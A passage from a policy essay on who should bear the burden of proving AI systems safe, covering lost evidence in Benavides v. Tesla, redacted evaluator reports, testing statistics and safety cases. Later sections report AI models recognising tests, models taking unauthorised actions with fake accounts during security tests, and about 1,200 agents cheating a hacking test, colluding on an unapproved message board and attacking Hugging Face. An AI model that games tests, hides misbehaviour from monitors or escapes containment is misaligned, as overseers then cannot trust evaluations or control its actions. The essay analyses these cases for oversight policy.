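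If evidence is missing, a court can sometimes assume that it would have hurt the party that lost it, which is called an adverse inference. Hay and Spier explain the logic with a defendant that is known to have perfect evidence of its conduct, such as an undisputed videotape, and expects to lose if nobody presents any evidence. If it still withholds the tape, the tape presumably shows that the defendant was careless.

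Federal courts apply this logic cautiously to electronic records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada set out the rule in *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023). A judge may tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage. Some courts used to be tougher, but the committee that rewrote the rule in 2015 rejected their approach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) explained this change in a case about a car dealer that had discarded its old emails while changing provider. The judge sanctioned the dealer but refused the remedy that its opponent, Chrysler, had requested.

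Intent is hard to prove when software deletes data automatically. In a 2022 dispute with Meta, a company called BrandTotal had lost relevant data this way, and the judge left the jury to decide whether its failure to keep the data was intentional, according to the law firm Sidley. A chatbot developer that deletes old conversations after 30 days and retires old models every year may destroy all the evidence Anna needs before it has heard of her. It would not have broken its duty to keep evidence, because that duty normally starts when a company has reason to expect a lawsuit. The federal rule also does not cover tests that the developer never ran.

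The EU's directive is easier on claimants here. If a developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, its product is presumed defective, whether or not the developer meant to deprive anyone of that evidence.

### Benavides v. Tesla

One family's lawsuit over a car crash shows how much can depend on a single file. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

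Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the "snapshot", a package of data showing what the car's cameras and computer had detected, and the video that Tesla can make from it. Tesla told them that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the package. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that in 2024, while preparing for trial without the data, the claimants' lawyers made a last attempt to find it and obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them in storage. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the lawyers objected that this might overwrite the data. He worked from a copy instead and found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

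The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that question. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She called Tesla's failure to find the data negligent but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy it, and the claimants now had all the evidence they had requested. She ordered Tesla to reimburse them for the cost of the search.

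At trial both sides used the recovered data. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at that speed is less than two seconds before impact. The claimants' lawyers said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching, and called it "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

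In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and it owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may have affected the punitive damages more than the compensation. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted the data. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked the appeals court to strike the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked it to throw out the entire verdict.

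Defenders of the ordinary rule can fairly cite this case, since the claimants bore the burden of proof, used discovery and won. But they won more than six years after the crash. They had lawyers who could pay experts, and they won because the police had kept a metal box. If that box had been wiped, the claimants would have needed an adverse inference. Bloom's findings suggest they wouldn't have got one, because she saw negligence rather than the intent that the federal rule requires.

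Someone suing over a hosted chatbot has no physical device to recover data from. Anna has her own conversation, and everything else is on the developer's servers. Recovering data from a device may be getting harder even for cars, since the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

A heavier burden of proof might also have led Tesla to produce the snapshot sooner. If Tesla had needed to justify Autopilot's design, as manufacturers do under *Barker*, and the data was as helpful as its lawyer said, the company would have had a strong reason to keep looking for it.

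A state judge in a separate Florida case was less forgiving, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded 2023 orders to produce certain internal reports, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had said it couldn't find any. It eventually handed over 123,000 pages of reports and other test documents, and one of its witnesses testified that the reports were easy to find by clicking on links, as Electrek reported. Courts can punish this sort of behaviour, but in that case it took about two years.

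### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Regulators and independent evaluators also depend on developers for evidence. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had far better access than any claimant is likely to get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

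METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Readers can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted what the report calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

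That is a reasonable concern. If faster AI research is itself the danger, publishing a way to speed it up would make things worse. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list much of what was missing. But redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

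But a company's public account can differ from its private one in important ways. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version would have had less reason to ask whether they had.

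Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies to competitors and the public, not to a regulator that can keep secrets. If the regulator has to prove danger, every document it doesn't see weakens its case. But if the developer has to prove safety, it can't use a document it withholds from the regulator, so it has to decide whether secrecy is worth losing that evidence.

Two sides with access to the same evidence can still disagree about what it shows, and someone then has to bear the burden of persuasion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

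### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

All of this assumes that the evidence exists. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose what they find. He considers this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks. In Anna's case, the former employee's warning is the best evidence of carelessness and the only thing that might expose the developer to punitive damages, so the company would have been safer in court if a manager had told staff never to discuss drug errors.

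Suppose a developer faces 100 lawsuits for $1 million each and is considering a study of whether its chatbot worsens delusions. Without the study, claimants have little evidence and win 10 suits, which costs the developer $10 million. If the study finds harm, it helps claimants win 60 suits. If it finds none, they win nothing. When both results are equally likely, the developer pays claimants $30 million on average if it runs the study, so it has a financial reason not to.

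The example leaves out the benefit of fixing the fault, which would prevent later suits. The argument is therefore weaker for a harm that will continue for years and stronger for one that is mostly in the past. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure that developers look for risks, but he doesn't conclude that courts should abandon liability.

California and New York require the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks, but nobody has to report how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about ibuprofen. A duty to test also works only if someone other than the developer has a say in the tests, because a developer can run a weak study to avoid results it would dislike.

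Lawmakers could instead protect companies that look for faults and report them honestly. American law has precedents. Federal courts don't let claimants use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Hospitals can keep certain safety analyses out of court, though not the patient's ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could shield a developer's analysis of a fault while leaving the chat logs and test results open to claimants. If it shielded the test results too, Anna would lose the evidence that discovery was supposed to give her, and companies would be tempted to label everything a safety report.

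The remaining reply is to adopt a presumption against developers that keep no records of reasonable tests. In the example, suppose this presumption lets claimants win 50 of the 100 suits when the developer hasn't run the study, with the rest failing on causation. The developer then pays $50 million if it doesn't run the study and still pays $30 million, plus the cost of the study, if it does. It therefore has a reason to run the study if it costs less than $20 million. The presumption has this effect even if it doesn't cover causation, and it doesn't apply to developers with decent records.

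The difficulty is deciding which records a company has to keep. Cen and colleagues describe how the judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted, and how OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. Many people would rather a company didn't store what they told a chatbot about their health. A duty to keep old model versions, their hidden instructions and the results of safety tests would raise far fewer privacy problems. It would also cover most of what Anna is missing, since she saved the conversation herself.

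## Whether a developer can show that a system is safe

Even with complete records, a developer can't show that a system is safe until somebody decides what the developer has to prove. "This chatbot is safe" is too vague to prove or disprove. A provable claim specifies a use, a harm and a failure rate that people will tolerate. For example, Anna's developer could claim that when adults ask about over-the-counter medicines, the chatbot approves a dangerous combination at most once in 10,000 questions. The rate can't be zero, because even careful pharmacists sometimes make this mistake.

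### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the developer asks the chatbot n test questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

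p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer who finds no dangerous answers among 3,000 can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a dangerous answer. The true rate may be far lower, but the test doesn't show that.

The developer would need about 30,000 clean answers to support its claim of 1 in 10,000, which is feasible. A limit of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials and still allows 1,000 harms in a billion uses. ChatGPT handles a billion messages in under nine hours, according to figures Hilbert cites. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for n trials, so the developer needs 4.7 million trials. A regulator content with 50% confidence, loosely "more likely than not", could accept about 700,000 clean trials for the same limit.

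Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that makers would have to test their cars for 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

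A chatbot can answer 3 million questions quickly, but somebody has to check the answers. If an automated checker misses half of the dangerous ones, finding none supports an upper limit of two dangerous answers in a million, rather than one.

A developer that can't prove its chatbot safe for everyone can still easily find a fault as common as the one in Anna's case. If the model approves the ibuprofen in 8% of runs, asking her question 36 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

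The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, and 30,000 rewordings of one question are not. It also assumes that the test questions resemble real use, in which people misspell the names of medicines or mention a blood thinner twenty messages before they ask about a painkiller. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for a prompt that fails and then share it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. Finally, the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use, which engineers can take for granted with a seat belt but not with AI.

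Counting also fails for disasters. Nobody can release a model 3 million times to see how often it helps somebody start a pandemic.

### How a safety case works

To assess the risk of rare disasters, engineers combine test results with reasoning in a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and people responsible for cars, health care and high-rise buildings now use them too.

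Anna's developer would start with its claim about 1 in 10,000 questions. It would then need an argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes as a bridge between the claim and what the developer knows or assumes. The developer might argue that the chatbot looks up every medicine in a database before it answers, that the database is accurate, and that the chatbot follows the database. Each of these smaller claims needs evidence. Pharmacists could audit the database, and the 30,000 test answers would show how often the chatbot departs from it.

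Someone then looks for possible flaws in the safety case, which engineers call defeaters. For example, a user might type a foreign brand name that isn't in the database, and the chatbot might answer from memory. The developer could make the chatbot refuse to answer when it finds no match, and run the tests again.

Some defeaters can't be ruled out by further evidence or better argument. For a case about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeater that employees may change their own behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agents. A case can still succeed with open defeaters, but if the developer bears the burden of persuasion, the regulator has to decide which ones it can accept.

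### Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, is a long argument with most of these parts. It covers several kinds of catastrophe. In one, AI automates research so quickly that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous aims of its own, causes disasters directly. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

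METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the evidence for that rating. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that the model could not easily replace one of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show its limits. The rating therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

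Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months at less than 50%. The other never answered the question directly. But "less than 50%" was the lowest answer on the form, so an employee who thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did everything else.

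METR agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

A regulator that could consider only the evidence the developer submitted should therefore have turned Anthropic down, even though METR thinks Anthropic's conclusion was right. If the regulator could also consider other evidence, it could have approved the model, but only after release, because that evidence came from months of public use. Releasing a model to a few customers first would produce some of that evidence at less risk, but it would not show what millions of users might do with the model.

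Arguments that a model can't do something also get harder to make as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

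By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of a different risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's monitoring. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it.

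Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 10% chance that monitoring fails. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that can conceal its aims from testers may also be good at concealing its actions from monitors. Monitoring would then fail when the model was dangerous, and the chance of both would be close to 10%. More safeguards help much less if the same ability defeats all of them.

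Outsiders have had limited chances to challenge this case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so the review should not carry much weight as an independent test of the case.

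### Models that recognise tests

One limitation Anthropic lists in its August case is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reported on a pre-release version of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

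A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but the developer can't assume so. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so those trials reveal nothing. If it suspects a test in 96% of 3 million trials, only 120,000 are informative. If no harm occurs in those, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one harm in 40,000 uses, or 25,000 in a billion, instead of one in a million. Even that limit may be too low, because the tests that don't arouse suspicion may be the ones in which harm was unlikely anyway.

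The developer needs to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, but there is little published evidence on this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the company's automated judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

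In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at AISI (2026), AI models took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests, though without causing real-world harm. Mythos 5 behaved worst, and newer models behaved better when researchers later examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improvement would be good evidence that the newer models are safer if it came from better training, but the results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use if it came from greater awareness. If nobody can settle the question, a developer can't rely on the improvement to prove that its system is safe, nor can an authority dismiss it when the burden is on the authority to prove danger.

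Test awareness doesn't matter much for Anna, because a model that has learned something false about ibuprofen will probably repeat it whether or not it recognises a test. Test awareness is mainly a problem for claims about how a model behaves when it could gain something by misbehaving, such as a higher score.

Developers can partly make up for weak tests by monitoring the model in use, often with a second AI system that reviews its actions and written reasoning. But monitoring is also getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. It also states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended.

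### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI learned in July 2026 that a safety test can itself cause harm. It was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to keep software from affecting anything outside it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the research group Redwood found in the records. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days on an unapproved message board to get the cheating past the scoring system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and many of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

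OpenAI had not ruled this out before it ran the tests. Any argument that the tests were safe would have relied on the sandboxes to keep the agents apart and contained, and the sandboxes did neither. The incident also undermines the assumption of independence. If a developer runs one agent alone 1,200 times and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 400 on the failure rate of a lone agent. It gives no limit for 1,200 agents that can share what they learn, because the developer has never tested them together.

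A single failure doesn't prove that containment is impossible, and some of the weaknesses may have been ordinary security flaws. After its own incident, AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is the right aim, because the safety of a test then depends on the containment instead of on the model. But Axios reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee such protection under current systems, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

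Rules that require developers to show safety before release would require more testing, but the harm to Hugging Face happened during that kind of testing. A duty to prove safety would therefore have to cover the tests too, starting with evidence that the developer can contain the agents it wants to test.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the investigation, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine or seize control from people. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but nobody can easily tell whether training made the models well behaved or only taught them to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even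 a few months ahead, because AI might begin to improve itself very quickly.

She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too general to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge it, competitors could copy safety methods that work, and the public could see which investigators are any good. Shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, would come later. Until then, she thinks companies should slow down as much as necessary to manage the risk themselves.

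In legal terms, Cotra is asking for a burden of production before anyone argues about the burden of persuasion. A comparison with medicines supports her. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug for lack of proof because companies and reviewers largely agree that proof means well-run trials with a comparison group. If a regulator demanded proof that a model would never escape human control, the regulator and the developer would first have to argue about what counts as proof.

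But regulators often have to decide before scientists agree. METR had no settled method for judging Opus 4.6 and reached a view by combining weak evidence from several sources. Without a settled method, such judgments are less reliable and more cases will be close, so the burden of persuasion matters more. The evidence Cotra wants may also take years to gather, and her proposal doesn't specify what should happen in the meantime to a model that is ready now.

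### Waiting, dropping the demand or proving less

Some people conclude that developers who can't show their system is safe should wait until they can. Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders now want AI development to slow down soon, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some of their training to improve safety.

Waiting works only if someone uses the time to produce better evidence. Competitors have to wait too, or the public will face the same danger from another company. The delay also has to cover use inside the company, because keeping a model from the public protects users like Anna but would not have protected Hugging Face. Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, but isn't slowing its development broadly. Some evidence comes only from wide use, as METR's review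 showed, so a strict rule could leave a safe system waiting indefinitely.

Others argue that requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban if none of them can do it, and that lawmakers should drop the requirement. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety isn't a property of a model, because it depends on how people use the model. The same email can be marketing in one setting and fraud in another, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them.

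The numbers partly support this. If a chatbot had 1,000 distinct uses, each with ten possible harms, its developer would have to prove 10,000 claims. If each claim required 30,000 trials without a failure, the developer would have to check 300 million answers, and start again with every major update.

Still, this objection is an argument against demanding proof for every use. Drug law doesn't demand that either, since doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that aren't on its label. To justify dropping the demand altogether, critics would have to show that no smaller set of claims is worth proving, or that something else would protect people. Lawsuits might do that for some ordinary injuries, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. The difficulty of proving safety also isn't evidence that a system is safe, and METR's failure to find the limits of Mythos 5 is, if anything,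 a reason for more caution.

The remaining option is to make developers prove narrower claims about the harms that matter most. Anna's developer could show that its chatbot rarely approves dangerous combinations of medicines. Otherwise, it could have the chatbot refer those questions to a pharmacist. A hospital could require similar evidence about its triage assistant, which has one use and a limited range of patients. Companies testing AI agents could have to show that the agents can't communicate with each other or reach the internet.

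This works only if somebody other than the developer chooses the claims, since a developer would prefer the easy ones. Even then, nobody can test whether the list is complete. One of Anthropic's eight claims in August was that it had considered enough of the ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and no number of successful trials can establish that. The claims must also stay true after release. A developer that hosts its own model can keep the safeguards it tested, but one that publishes the model for download can't stop somebody from removing them.

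Even a narrow safety claim about loss of control may hold only for one model, under one set of safeguards, for a few months. A regulator could let such a claim expire and make the developer renew it, much as Anthropic's draft bill would require repeated outside evaluations. The regulator would also need to decide in advance what happens if a developer can't renew a claim about a model that millions of people already use.

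## What each kind of mistake costs

A regulator that can't tell whether an AI system is safe still has to allow it or restrict it, and either choice could be wrong. The strength of the evidence of danger it should require before restricting the system depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### How likely harm has to be

Suppose p is the probability that a system is harmful, C1 is the cost of wrongly restricting it and C2 is the cost of wrongly allowing it. Restricting the system is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × C2. The regulator should therefore restrict the system when:

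p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides and dividing by C1 + C2 gives:

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for restricting the system is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly allowing the system is a hundred times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The formula can also give a threshold above one half. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes how John Kaplan applied it to criminal trials in the 1960s. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should be at least 91% sure before they convict.

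The formula supports different burdens for ordinary and catastrophic harms. If blocking a safe chatbot's medical answers would do about as much harm as allowing a dangerous one's, the regulator should act only when harm is more likely than not, and the burden of persuasion matters only when harm and safety are equally likely. But suppose holding back a new model for six months would cost $10 billion if it was safe, and releasing it would cost $1 trillion if it was dangerous enough to help somebody start a pandemic. The regulator should hold the model back unless it is at least 99% sure that the model is safe, which in practice puts a heavy burden of persuasion on the developer.

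In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, Page (1983) works through an example much like the Bendectin suits. Ten million women take a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and each gets relief worth $30 more than the drug costs, for a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug causes birth defects, it injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. Restricting a safe drug loses the $300 million benefit. Allowing a harmful one causes a net loss of $700 million, because the women still get their relief. Restricting the drug therefore has the lower expected loss if the probability that it causes birth defects is above 30%.

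Page then imagines 1,000 similar cases. The evidence suggests a 10% chance of harm in 300 of them, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. The table shows what happens if courts act at Page's threshold or at the usual one, with the same costs in every case.

| | Act above 30% | Act above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drugs restricted | 340 | 40 |
| Harmful drugs allowed | 30 | 230 |
| Total mistakes | 370 | 270 |
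| Cost of the mistakes | $123 billion | $173 billion |

The lower threshold produces more mistakes, but they cost less in total.

Judges usually defend the 50% standard by saying that a wrong verdict for the claimant is no worse than a wrong verdict for the defendant. That is true of the money in one lawsuit, since either mistake costs one side $1 million. But Page points out that the verdict also affects companies' later decisions about which drugs to sell, and the two mistakes seldom do equal harm there.

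A court could keep the ordinary standard and ask whether the risk is more likely than not above the threshold. Page shows that this can be too lenient when the threshold is low. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk of disaster is 0.5% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. The average risk is 4.3%, more than four times a threshold of 1%. But the judge allows the release because the risk is probably below 1%. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could lose a case this way even if the judge handled the evidence perfectly.

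The result depends heavily on what counts as a cost. Jellema notes that people who all accept the ten-to-one ratio for criminal trials still reach standards of proof between 55% and 95%, because they value correct verdicts differently. Page solves this problem in principle by measuring each cost as the difference between the wrong decision and the right one, but someone still has to estimate how bad an outcome such as a pandemic would be.

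### Effects on behaviour before any case arises

The formula suits decisions about what a company may do next. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compares such decisions to driving tests. An examiner should want to be surer about a driver who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist.

A lawsuit over past harm is different because the verdict can only influence how other companies behave in future. Kaplow would therefore choose the standard of proof by its effect on that behaviour. A lower standard deters more of the harmful conduct, but it also has a chilling effect, as companies give up useful activities for fear of being wrongly held liable.

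Suppose courts made it easier to prove that a chatbot's medical answers were defective. Three careless developers respond by withdrawing answers that did $200 million more harm than good per developer, so the public gains $600 million. Ten careful developers also withdraw answers, worth $40 million per developer, so the public loses $400 million. The gain is larger than the loss, so the lower standard is worth having. If 20 careful developers had withdrawn their answers, the loss would have been $800 million and the lower standard would have been a mistake. The ordinary standard depends only on the probability that the developer in court was careless, which this calculation doesn't use.

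A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of wrong verdicts against careful companies. If it deters fewer careless companies, more people get hurt, and the investigations that follow sometimes lead to the wrong company.

Kaplow also gives a reason to demand strong evidence when the government brings the case, since officials may use the courts against their opponents. That supports Anthropic's wish to guard against abuse of a power to halt models. But the same high standard would protect a developer whose model was dangerous, and Kaplow's analysis of permissions sets the threshold very low when the possible harm is great.

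### What lawsuits have done to innovation and safety

Kaplow's approach needs evidence on how companies respond to liability. AI liability is too new to have produced much, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Average liability costs raised research spending, relative to the size of the firm's business, by 15%, but very high costs reduced innovation. The firms may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a study of what happened when the law changed.

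In a 2017 study, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared American states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice with states that didn't. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly in the states that reduced liability. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite this as evidence against the common view that liability stifles innovation. A plausible explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment.

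Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), points the other way. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied material for the implants. Large suppliers then left the market because their possible liability far exceeded their profits from implants. The study found a large fall in implant innovation, but no significant change in patenting of the materials themselves. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to small chatbot firms could end up in DuPont's position. If one of those firms files for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, injured people will look for a richer defendant, and the supplier may stop serving risky customers.

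The 2024 study covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. When a firm faced mass litigation over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. Other firms making that type also applied less often, but their drop was smaller. Applications for other types of device did not fall, and applications for the affected type recovered soon after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo found no sign that patenting slowed.

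A faulty device could cause both the lawsuits and the fall in new products, so Galasso and Luo looked for changes in litigation that had other causes. For 20 years the FDA had kept some reports of harm, on about 100 types of device, in a database that it never made public, and this secrecy affected how likely lawsuits were. In 2008 a Supreme Court ruling made it harder to sue over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Comparisons based on the database and on the ruling both confirmed the main result. Devices introduced during and after litigation were also safer than earlier ones, judged partly by how often reports of problems involved death or injury.

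People who worry about losing AI's benefits can point out that the litigation lasted about seven years on average, which is several generations of AI models. People who worry about harm can answer that the firms kept inventing and ended up selling safer devices. Both readings are fair, but the study is better evidence that lawsuits temporarily slow one product line than that they would stop AI progress altogether.

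Liability can also change how carefully customers behave. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) explains that by the early 1990s, makers of small aircraft faced suits over planes they had built decades before. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, when Congress ended the makers' liability for planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to estimate the effect on accidents. According to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the end of liability was associated with a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident, largely because people flew somewhat less and changed how they flew.

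Similarly, Anna might have asked a pharmacist if she had known that she couldn't sue the developer. But a pilot can judge the dangers of an old plane far better than most people can judge a chatbot's medical advice, and hospital patients can't protect themselves against an AI-assisted cyberattack. Manufacturers had also built those planes long before the law changed, so the study can't show whether they would design new ones less carefully without the threat of lawsuits.

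### What approval did to new drugs

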